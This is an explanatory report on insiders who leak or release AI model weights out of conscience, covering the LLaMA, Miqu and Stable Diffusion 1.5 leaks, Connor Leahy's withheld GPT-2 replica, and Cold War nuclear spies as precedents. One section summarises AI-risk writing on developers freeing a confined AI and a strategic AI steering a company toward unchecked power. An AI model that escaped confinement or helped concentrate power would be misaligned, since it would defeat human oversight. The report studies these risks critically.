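# Insiders who leak or release AI systems on grounds of conscience

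## What it means to leak or release an AI model on grounds of conscience

A release on grounds of conscience occurs when an insider at an AI organisation gives one of its models to outsiders without permission, to prevent a wrong that the insider expects the organisation to commit. An insider is anyone with access that the public lacks, such as an employee, a contractor, a partner's engineer or an outside tester. The wrong might be illegal surveillance, or an attempt by a small group to take power. The motive resembles a whistleblower's, but the insider hands over the model itself rather than information about the wrong, and most of the moral and legal questions arise from that difference.

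### What model weights are and who can reach them

A modern AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts them step by step until the model's output fits the training data and the developer's corrections. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Training a leading model takes a company with an enormous number of computers, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

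Most people who use the models of a frontier lab (a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general models) never have a copy of the weights. They send text to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive an answer. The company can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In an October 2023 statement included in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its proprietary, unreleased models only with its technology partner Microsoft, and that other outsiders used its most capable models through the API.

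Inside a lab, too, the people able to release a model can be a small fraction of the staff. RAND, an American research organisation, has advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with authorised access to weights and to set up insider-threat programmes. So the people who learn of a planned misuse and the people who could release the model may hardly overlap. For example, a lawyer who has read the troubling contract may have no access to the weights.

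### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Some developers deliberately put a model's weights online for anyone to download. These open-weight models are often loosely called "open source", though most developers keep back the training data and the code that produced the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call publication "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models and so has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts from more than 30 countries contributed, calls publication "irreversible".

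Each download of a released model is a complete working copy that its holder can copy again, so deleting the original leaves the others in place. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer can no longer watch for patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source, and that a repair reaches only those users who choose to install it. Further fine-tuning can remove safeguards trained into the weights, such as refusing dangerous requests, and once one person has done this, everyone else can download the result. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions with safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

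A leak can give the public a model that its developer considered acceptable only with restricted access. Tse and colleagues argue that developers who plan to publish a model should set stricter limits on its dangerous capabilities beforehand, because restricting access to a closed model reduces some of the risk. A lab that never meant to publish may have used the looser standard. If an insider then puts the weights online, the company's monitoring and account bans don't apply to the leaked copies.

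Two facts limit the damage from a leak, and both also limit what an insider could hope to gain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, so equally capable models may soon be lawfully available. The leaked model would then no longer pose a unique danger or provide a unique counterweight to the lab. The largest models also take many computers and real expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An insider who hopes to empower ordinary citizens may find that other companies and governments are the first to use the model.

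### Five things an insider can do

An insider who expects a wrong has other courses open, and can try several of them in turn.

| Act | What leaves the organisation | Who receives it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | Nothing | Managers, safety staff or the board | Yes. The insider can drop the objection |
| Resigning in public | The person, what the person knows, and a statement | The public and former colleagues | Partly. The person can return to similar work, but the statement stays |
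| Reporting to an authority | Information about a particular wrong or danger | A regulator, prosecutor or legislator | Partly. The authority can close the case and keep the material confidential |
| Giving documents to the press | Internal records | Journalists, then their readers | Only before publication |
| Releasing the model | The weights | One chosen recipient, or anyone at all | No |

If an internal objection rests on a mistake, the usual harm is to the objector's standing. A public resignation goes further, but the person who resigns still chooses how much to say.

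With a report to an authority, or documents for a newspaper, a second judgement comes between the insider and the outcome. An official can investigate and find nothing. An editor can ask the company for its side, and can hold back a page that would help a criminal. (The law also treats these acts very differently, and protects some reports to authorities far better than it protects disclosures to the press.)

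Christopher Wylie's disclosure in 2018 is an example from the technology industry. Wylie had worked at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and said he came up with the idea of harvesting some 50 million Facebook profiles to aim political advertising at their owners. He told his story to the press and risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements. Federal inquiries followed, as the law professor Katyal recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Wylie disclosed what the firm had done, which gave readers grounds to demand an investigation but did not equip them to run the targeting operation themselves.

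Users can run a published model without going through an editor or official. The insider may instead give the weights to a single recipient, perhaps a university or another government. This is still an unauthorised release, because the term covers any transfer of weights to outsiders without the permission of the organisation that controls them. The recipient could later delete the files, but nobody else could be sure that no copy remained.

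### Information and capability

In whistleblowing, an insider discloses information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The effect depends on other people, such as a regulator who opens a case or a board that changes its mind, so little happens if nobody believes the whistleblower. Releasing a model, by contrast, needs nobody's agreement to have an effect, and it gives the model's capabilities equally to people who share the insider's fear and people who would like to commit the same wrong.

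Leaking a model also leaves the organisation's own copy in place. A company that planned to spy on its users with the model can still do so. Any protection must come from what the new holders do with their copies or from the company's embarrassment, which a newspaper story could have caused without the release of the weights.

Weights also prove little about intentions. They show what a model can do, but the evidence of a plan to misuse it lies in contracts, messages and orders. The one exception is when the wrong is inside the model, as it would be if executives had secretly trained it to favour their own interests. The weights would then be evidence. One benefit of open weights, according to Tse and colleagues, is that outside researchers can compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour. Some research into a model's inner workings also requires the weights themselves.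 But a few competent examiners with controlled access could do this work, which doesn't require giving the model to everyone.

The line between information and capability blurs when an insider leaks a lab's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Unlike weights, which are a discrete digital object, these insights are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They are information in the ordinary sense, but they also confer capability. According to the study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insider who gave a newspaper a full training method, thinking it was only paperwork, would be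 passing on part of the means to build a model trained that way. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make it.

A workable way to distinguish leaking information about a model from leaking the model itself is to ask what the recipient can do afterwards. Someone who receives a memo about an illegal contract can judge the contract and try to stop it, while someone who receives the model's weights can use them to do the work the contract describes.

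### Motives, and the misuses an insider might fear

People might release a model for different reasons. In this report, a release is one of conscience only if the person acts out of fear that their own organisation will misuse the model.

Belief in openness is the motive most easily confused with conscience. Tse and colleagues set out the case for open weights: outsiders can check the model, poorer researchers can build on it, and power over AI spreads beyond a few firms and countries. Someone moved by these arguments might release a model from a lab that had done nothing wrong, whereas an insider who fears a particular misuse no longer has a reason to act if the lab credibly gives up its plan.

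Another motive is concern for the AI itself. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and building systems that threaten humanity. An employee worried about mistreatment might think that confining the system violates its rights. But publishing it would be a strange remedy, because anyone could then run, copy and retrain it.

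Other leakers want money or status, and may sell to a competitor or seek the admiration of an online community. Some leaks are accidental. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat employees who let sensitive know-how slip in casual conversation or at conferences as a major risk. Leakers can also have mixed motives. Outsiders mostly have to take their word for what those motives are, and a person who wants attention has a reason to claim they acted on conscience.

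The other four acts could achieve more against some of the misuses that might move an insider to act than against others. Unlawful surveillance, such as a company using a model to read its customers' private messages, is the simplest case, because there is a law against it, an authority responsible for enforcing that law, and probably a paper trail. The case is less simple if the surveillance is for the same government to which the insider would have to report it.

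Military use is harder to classify, because much of it is legal. One worry is that human control becomes a formality. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) cites a Human Rights Watch report on automatic defence systems whose operators had seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. An engineer may find it intolerable to contribute to such a weapon and yet have no wrongdoing to report. The dispute is then over policy, and an elected government may have already decided to allow the weapon.

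The gravest fear is that a company's executives, or a government that controls the company, will use AI to seize power. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists "AI-Enabled Dictatorship" among possible catastrophes, and describes regimes that are both unusually repressive and unusually long-lived. Concentration of power is a broader term for a state in which one company, government or small group can use AI to act without effective checks by others. The argument for releasing a model is strongest when an insider fears a seizure of power, because internal objections and reports to an authority both rely on someone in charge being honest. If the people in charge are the conspirators, they will receive the complaints, and the insider may conclude that only an irreversible act would help. But one person on one team would find it very hard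 to verify that the people in charge are conspiring.

### Voluntary release in the literature on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have usually pictured a leak as a theft or an accident, in which a company hurries, neglects security and loses a system to people with bad intentions. Kaj Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers developers who release an AI on purpose. Sotala was responding to a common proposal to confine a powerful AI so that it could not act on the world. He argued that confinement is a social problem as well as a technical one, because the people in charge must want to keep the AI confined, and one careful group's success achieves little if another group later releases its own AI.

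*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) lists five reasons why an AI's creators might release it "voluntarily": economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical reasons, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperate circumstances.

Sotala's ethical reason for releasing an AI is concern for the AI rather than fear of the organisation, so it differs from the grounds of conscience in this report. In the 2016 forerunner of the chapter, Sotala imagined a designer who comes to see the AI as "something like their child" and feels that it deserves to act autonomously, even if the designer knows that it cannot suffer. The chapter keeps this image, and its Polish translation (Sotala 2024) describes the AI as acting in society without any external constraints. Sotala's "release" means letting an AI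 act in the world by itself, which developers could do without giving anyone a copy of its weights.

Another of the chapter's scenarios does involve misuse by a developer. Google follows the advice of a strategic AI, takes "increasingly questionable actions" and becomes too powerful for society to stop. Sotala doesn't describe any employee who objects, let alone one who leaks.

Of Sotala's five reasons, desperation comes closest to the reasoning of a frightened insider. Sotala takes the example from the economist James Miller. A person near death, or on the losing side of a war, might free even a dangerous AI, because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Sotala calls this rational if the person cares mainly about their own survival. An insider who believed that a coup was days away could reason the same way on behalf of a whole country, but would be risking the safety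 of people who had no say in the decision.

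## Leaked and released AI models, and what moved the people responsible

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a frontier lab's employee releasing model weights to stop the lab from misusing them. The nearest cases each fit only part of that description. An outside researcher with approved access probably leaked Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a customer's employee leaked a model made by the French company Mistral in 2024. The start-up Runway published an image model in 2022 against the wishes of a company that had helped make it. In 2019 a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish a language model on principle, but he had built it himself and ultimately kept it private.

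### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat much larger models in benchmark tests, including Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

Academics, industrial laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided case by case. Meta said in its announcement, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that it wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". On 3 March, about a week after this scheme began, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent (a file-sharing link) that let anyone download the models. Vice called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary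 AI model to the public.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, told a journalist three days later that he didn't think a Meta employee was responsible. He believed the leaker was one of the outsiders Meta had approved, and that Meta could probably work out which one. If he was right, the leaker had access that the public lacked but didn't know Meta's internal plans, and so probably knew of no particular misuse to prevent. The leaker isn't known to have explained the leak, and could have objected to the restrictions on principle or wanted to impress other users of 4chan.

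Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company would continue its open research. Meta also sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies. At least one page went offline, but other copies continued to circulate.

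Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta was now in "the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no permission to use the model, while any criminal who looked for it could get it. Any unauthorised release would create the same problem, because a leaker can hand over the files but can't grant a licence. A university or a company with careful lawyers may therefore avoid a leaked model that less scrupulous people use freely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, and that each one in wide circulation raised the chance that somebody would discover a dangerous ability in it.

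After the leak, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how many researchers had received the weights and what Meta had done to assess the risk. In the letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they said Meta should have foreseen the leak and warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. After three months, they could point to little actual misuse. Someone had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University had also withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot its researchers built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. VentureBeat's *Meta and Google news adds fuel to the open source AI fire* notes that Stanford had obtained the weights lawfully, so the leak didn't cause that problem.

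The senators' short list covered only three months, and Meta couldn't monitor the leaked copies, so the list doesn't prove that the leak was harmless.

The benefits were easier to see. VentureBeat credits the leak, rather than Meta's official release, with first giving developers around the world full access to a GPT-quality language model. Fortune (2024) reports that they took to it because it was free and state-of-the-art. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* calls LLaMA "half-published, half-leaked" and traces an open-source movement for language models to it.

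### Whether the leak made Meta open its models

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Meta had at first fought the spread of the leaked weights. If the leak caused the change, one anonymous person redirected the policy of one of the world's largest companies, and insiders who hope to force a lab to change course would have an encouraging precedent.

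Some evidence supports this. According to Fortune, Meta was still debating in the summer of 2023 whether to release Llama 2, so the company apparently hadn't decided before the leak. By then its executives had seen how eagerly developers took up the first model. The leak had also weakened one argument for caution, since a fairly similar model was already circulating.

But Meta was moving towards openness before March. It had presented the original LLaMA as "further democratizing access" to AI research, and it gave approved outsiders the complete weights while OpenAI offered its newest models only through its own servers. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* traces the decision to early 2023, when ChatGPT's success had left Meta feeling overlooked. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed opening the language model, and the company's lawyers warned that this could bring trouble with regulators.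 Meta would still have wanted to catch up with OpenAI without the leak.

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper Meta released with the model, says that an open approach draws on the "collective wisdom" of people who work with AI and spreads expertise more widely. Zuckerberg wrote that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress", as Fortune (2023) reported. These explanations don't establish whether a leak influenced Meta, because a company would probably give such reasons either way.

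The later history fits a commercial explanation better. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". A year later he wrote a memo on superintelligence that didn't mention open source, and Quartz relayed a New York Times report that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using competitors' closed models. The 2023 leak may have contributed to Meta's openness, but it didn't commit the company to staying open.

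The leak probably made an existing plan easier to carry out. Meta might well have published something like Llama 2 without the leak, perhaps later or on stricter terms. An insider at a lab that sells access to a closed model couldn't expect the same result, because that lab would lose revenue by publishing and could respond to a leak by tightening its security.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that another Meta model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, reportedly leaked before its open release. Meta was about to publish the weights itself, so this leak could change even less, only making them available sooner.

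### Mistral's "Miqu"

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day, and people who tried the model noticed that it resembled the work of Mistral, a Paris company that had already published several open-weight models. VentureBeat reported at the time that some suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

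Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation within days. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 and had given it to a few customers. The leaked version was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely so that it would run on weaker computers. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model.

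The customer's employee was an insider in the broad sense, with lawful access through a business partner. Mensch's phrase is the only public evidence of the motive, and as an executive he had good reason to make the episode sound harmless. Still, enthusiasm is a plausible explanation, since Mistral was popular among people who favoured open models and nobody had accused it of planning to do anything sinister with this model.

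Mistral's response was mild. Mensch didn't demand the removal of the files, and commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the model taken down. In early tests by users, Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most measures, and on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. So the public got a better model than Mistral had chosen to publish. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it had newer models by then, and Mensch used the occasion to advertise its progress. The leak can't explain Mistral's openness, since the company was already publishing weights before it happened.

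### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, had several developers, whereas LLaMA and Miqu each had one with a clear claim to control the weights. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published in August 2022 by the start-up Stability AI, credits Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, with leading the work. Stability AI supplied computing power and had its own team on the project. The model had roughly a billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models.

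Stability AI had planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with researchers, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted version appeared. Stability AI officially released the model to the public the same month, under a licence that allowed people to modify it and distribute their versions.

On 20 October 2022, Runway put version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face (Hugging Face, 2022). Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of the company's intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in a public discussion titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*. He wrote that Hugging Face didn't know what agreements existed between the two companies, and asked both to explain themselves there. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been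 "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability AI for the "compute donation" used to retrain the model. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the page stayed up.

Valenzuela said Runway was motivated by its mission to "empower anyone to create the impossible". Several users on the discussion page thought Stability AI was holding the new version back while it looked for ways to prevent sexual images and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), after a US congresswoman had complained about the model. In their view, Runway had kept a promise to the public. Others accused Runway of using a famous name to get attention. Valenzuela's statement supports neither theory, and Runway could easily have had both a belief in openness and a commercial interest.

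It is doubtful that this release was unauthorised. Stability AI's announcement had named a Runway researcher as one of the two leaders of the work, and the company soon dropped its objection. The dispute still matters for judging insiders, because AI developers often work with partners, and people on a joint project may sincerely disagree about who has the right to publish. Someone who thinks a partner is wrongly withholding a model can believe that releasing it breaks no promise.

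Runway later took its page down, but other people already had copies. The Hugging Face page *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is one of those where a user has reposted the model as an archive.

### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. Because the company feared that people would use it to automate fake news, spam and false accounts, it at first published only a version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong, while critics dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

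Leahy was then a student at the Technical University of Munich. He had no access to OpenAI's weights, so he trained his own model of the same size. He estimated that this took about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros, on top of free computing from a Google programme for researchers. He announced on 6 June 2019 (Leahy, 2019) that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish the result on 1 July.

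*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion post on the forum LessWrong named after Leahy's second essay, quotes his reasons at length. He strongly disagreed with OpenAI's policy and argued that releasing the technology might make society confront misinformation on the internet. But he also asked readers to prove him wrong before July and promised to change course if they did. His explanation was about 11,000 words long, and he later said he had read every comment and message he received.

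Three OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, talked with Leahy for about an hour. Leahy learned that OpenAI had debated the matter internally more than he had realised, and Clark told him more about the possible dangers. This reassured him but didn't convince him to hold the model back. He changed his mind after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

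On 13 June Leahy announced that he wouldn't publish. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but he was now concerned about the precedent that publishing would set. At some point, he wrote, "someone will create something truly dangerous", and by then researchers would need shared norms that let a developer delay a release without ridicule or a loss of standing. If others always overrode cautious developers, those developers would have less reason to be cautious next time. So he thought it right to respect OpenAI's concern even if it was mistaken in this case.

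The post's author praised him for escaping the unilateralist's curse, in which a group whose members can each act alone tends to act too often because the most optimistic member decides. Leahy's case is unusually well documented, and it suggests that a person with a principled plan to release a model can be open to argument. But little depended on his decision, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the small model that OpenAI had already published. A commenter reported that Leahy agreed the decision was symbolic. Another suggested that attention from prestigious people had swayed him, and that he might have published out of spite if they had been hostile.

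Commenters also disagreed about Leahy's method. One thought he should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum. The post's author replied that the private talk with OpenAI hadn't changed Leahy's mind, and that Shlegeris had confirmed he wouldn't have contacted Leahy without the public announcement. An insider who fears misuse of a model usually can't announce a leak weeks ahead and ask for objections, as Leahy did, because that would give the employer time to prevent it.

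Leahy's restraint didn't keep the technology from the public for long. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported that students at Brown University had reproduced GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, ending with the full model. Leahy didn't turn against open models in general. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, he became a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that went on to train language models and publish their weights.

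### Break-ins and accidents

Other models and secrets have leaked without an insider choosing to release them. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and illustrations, and its image model spread online. One participant in the argument over Runway claimed that the NovelAI model was derived from Stable Diffusion and that the original licence therefore let anyone share it. That is a justification for using a stolen model and does not explain why the intruders took it.

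Neither of the two exposures at Anthropic in 2026 publicly released any weights. In March the company left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed "human error", according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). In April a small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to some 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Despite the headline, this was unauthorised use of a model on somebody else's computers, so Anthropic could still cut such users off.

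### How much the missing case proves

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, the company said, had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. This is the closest recent report about a frontier lab's own staff, but the accusation didn't concern a release of weights, and an employer's description of a breach is poor evidence of the employees' motives.

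No insider is known to have leaked a model on grounds of conscience, but this is better evidence that nobody has done so publicly than that nobody has done so privately. When LLaMA and Miqu appeared online, people ran them and compared them with other models within days, and Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed where Miqu had come from. The weights of a leading closed model would attract far more attention. But if an insider quietly gave weights to one university or one foreign government, the recipient would have good reason to keep it secret. The lab might never find out, or might choose not to tell the public.

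Leaks are also easier to notice than to explain. The person who leaked LLaMA is anonymous, and Mensch never named the person who leaked Miqu. Either could have had a reason of conscience that nobody has heard, though this seems unlikely, because someone who leaks a model to prevent a wrong would normally want others to know what the wrong is, and can explain it anonymously. Court cases, such as prosecutions for stealing AI secrets, sometimes reveal motives, but only when investigators have found a suspect.

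*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted, with LLaMA as its example, that weights would leak often. Only a few cases have become public since. This may be because security has improved, or because people who want a capable model can now lawfully download one. Neither explanation would tell us much about whether insiders would act on conscience. Frontier labs have held very powerful models for only a few years, only some of their staff can access the weights, and nobody knows how many of those people have believed that their employer was about to commit a grave wrong. If hardly any have, the absence of a release doesn't show how they would behave in a real emergency.

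## Earlier insiders who gave away a technology or its secrets

No insider is confirmed to have released an AI system on grounds of conscience, but insiders have given away other powerful technologies or their secrets. The closest case is Theodore Hall, a physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union during the Second World War and later said he had feared an American monopoly. An AI insider might reason the same way if they thought one company or government was about to become too powerful. Historians have also had decades to study what Hall achieved.

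### Theodore Hall and the atomic bomb

Hall arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the bomb, in January 1944. He was 18 and the project's youngest physicist. He worked on the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal until it sustains a chain reaction. That October, on leave in New York, he went looking for a Soviet official. The director of a company that handled Soviet films sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who also worked for Soviet intelligence.

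Kurnakov's report of their meeting survives in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, a collection of notes from KGB files. He asked Hall why he would reveal American secrets for the Soviet Union's sake. Hall answered that it was the only country anyone could trust with the bomb. He said that since nobody could take the bomb away from the others, the Soviets should at least know about it and follow the experiments, so that nobody could blackmail them at the peace conference. He then handed over a report he had written in advance. With the help of his Harvard friend Saville Sax, he passed on more over the next year, including details of the plutonium bomb. According to the KGB notes, handing over the first report had been Sax's idea.

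Hall explained himself publicly only in the 1990s, after the US government declassified Soviet cables that named him. The Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) quotes him as saying he had worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression". His wife wrote in her memoir, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, that he had seen economic collapse help fascists to power in Europe and thought it could happen in America, whose government might then use the bomb to dictate to the world.

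In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, distrusts this account. He thinks the balance of power was an easier motive to claim in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that ego played a large part. The Independent's *Obituary* also warned that the story of how and why Hall became a spy comes mainly from Hall himself.

Kurnakov's report shows that Hall did talk about preventing blackmail in 1944, so he didn't invent that reason fifty years later. But Kurnakov recorded nothing about a depression or American fascism, and he described a man who was hardly neutral, who trusted the Soviets with the bomb and wished the other side didn't have it. (Kurnakov may have exaggerated this loyalty to impress Moscow.) Hall also said in 1997 that he had expected only a brief contact, to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but in Kurnakov's account he arrived with a written report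 and offered to supply news of the experiments. According to the Nuclear Museum, he kept passing information after the war, including about the hydrogen bomb.

Later in life, Hall admitted that he had been "far too sure of myself" and had misjudged the Soviet state, though he still thought he had been essentially right. In a 1997 memorandum he wrote that the danger he had wanted to prevent "probably wouldn't happen anyhow". If he already thought so when he gave away the secrets, he took an irreversible step to reduce a risk he considered small.

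Hall faced few consequences. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors couldn't use the decoded cables without revealing that the United States could read them. Gusterson (2023) adds that an Air Force general quietly blocked the investigation to protect Hall's brother, a leading missile engineer. Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and had a distinguished career in biophysics.

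### How much time the espionage saved

Hall didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was passing similar information to the Soviets. Fuchs was a committed communist, and according to the KGB notes, he refused a payment of $1,000. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly close together. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report held by Papers Past. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer, whose account appeared in Salon (2017), that the spies had saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Gusterson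 puts the time saved by Fuchs and Hall together at about two years, a figure his publisher corrected from five. Dean had reason to stress the damage and Flerov had reason to play down the help, so their agreement gives the estimate some support.

Wellerstein thinks any such number is hard to establish, because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. Igor Kurchatov, who led their programme, couldn't tell his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they investigated independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York 1995, drawing on the historian David Holloway). The spies' information was also mainly about the easier part of the job. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of building a bomb is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. The Soviets had some intelligence about this, but had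 to solve most of it on their own.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the usual estimates are right, it would have taken until 1950 or 1951 without the secrets Hall and Fuchs passed on, and the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of about four. Some Americans had predicted a test around 1950 or 1951. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an early forecast of 1951, although the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970.

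### Whether it made the world safer

The journalist David Lindorff believes that it did. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) describes his view that Hall and Fuchs broke the monopoly and so made possible mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Hall suggested that the United States might otherwise have dropped the bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, someone who thought international control of the bomb desirable but unattainable, and who feared American aggression while the advantage lasted, could see sharing the secrets as the lesser evil.

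Lindorff is right, though, only if the United States would have done in the extra year or two what it hadn't done in the previous four. This is conceivable, because the Korean War began in June 1950. But having the bomb may also have made Stalin more willing to support that war.

The espionage was an attempt to restrain American nuclear power, but it had at least one effect that neither man wanted. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations about Fuchs influenced President Truman's order in early 1950 for an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more destructive weapon than the atomic bomb.

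Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied weapons scientists, asked a designer of the first Soviet bomb how he felt about having given it to Stalin. The man replied that he could finally sleep, because his country was safe from the Americans. Gusterson still thinks that a world resting on nuclear deterrence is "nothing to celebrate". History Today considers speeding up the Soviet bomb by two years or less insignificant compared with a confrontation that lasted for decades. This seems the most reasonable view. If the Soviets would soon have had the bomb anyway, Hall neither saved the world, as his admirers believe, nor did it the historic damage that American politicians alleged.

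### Joseph Rotblat, who resigned

Joseph Rotblat had some of the same information as Hall but acted differently. Gusterson writes that Hall was troubled by reports that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, had called the Soviet Union the bomb's real target. Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, later recalled hearing Groves say much the same at a private dinner. He had joined because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Once it was clear that Germany would not build one, he asked to leave.

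Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*. Although leaving was lawful, US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to the record of an interview with him at Digital Commonwealth. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement, quotes his account of a thick security file that accused him of being a spy.

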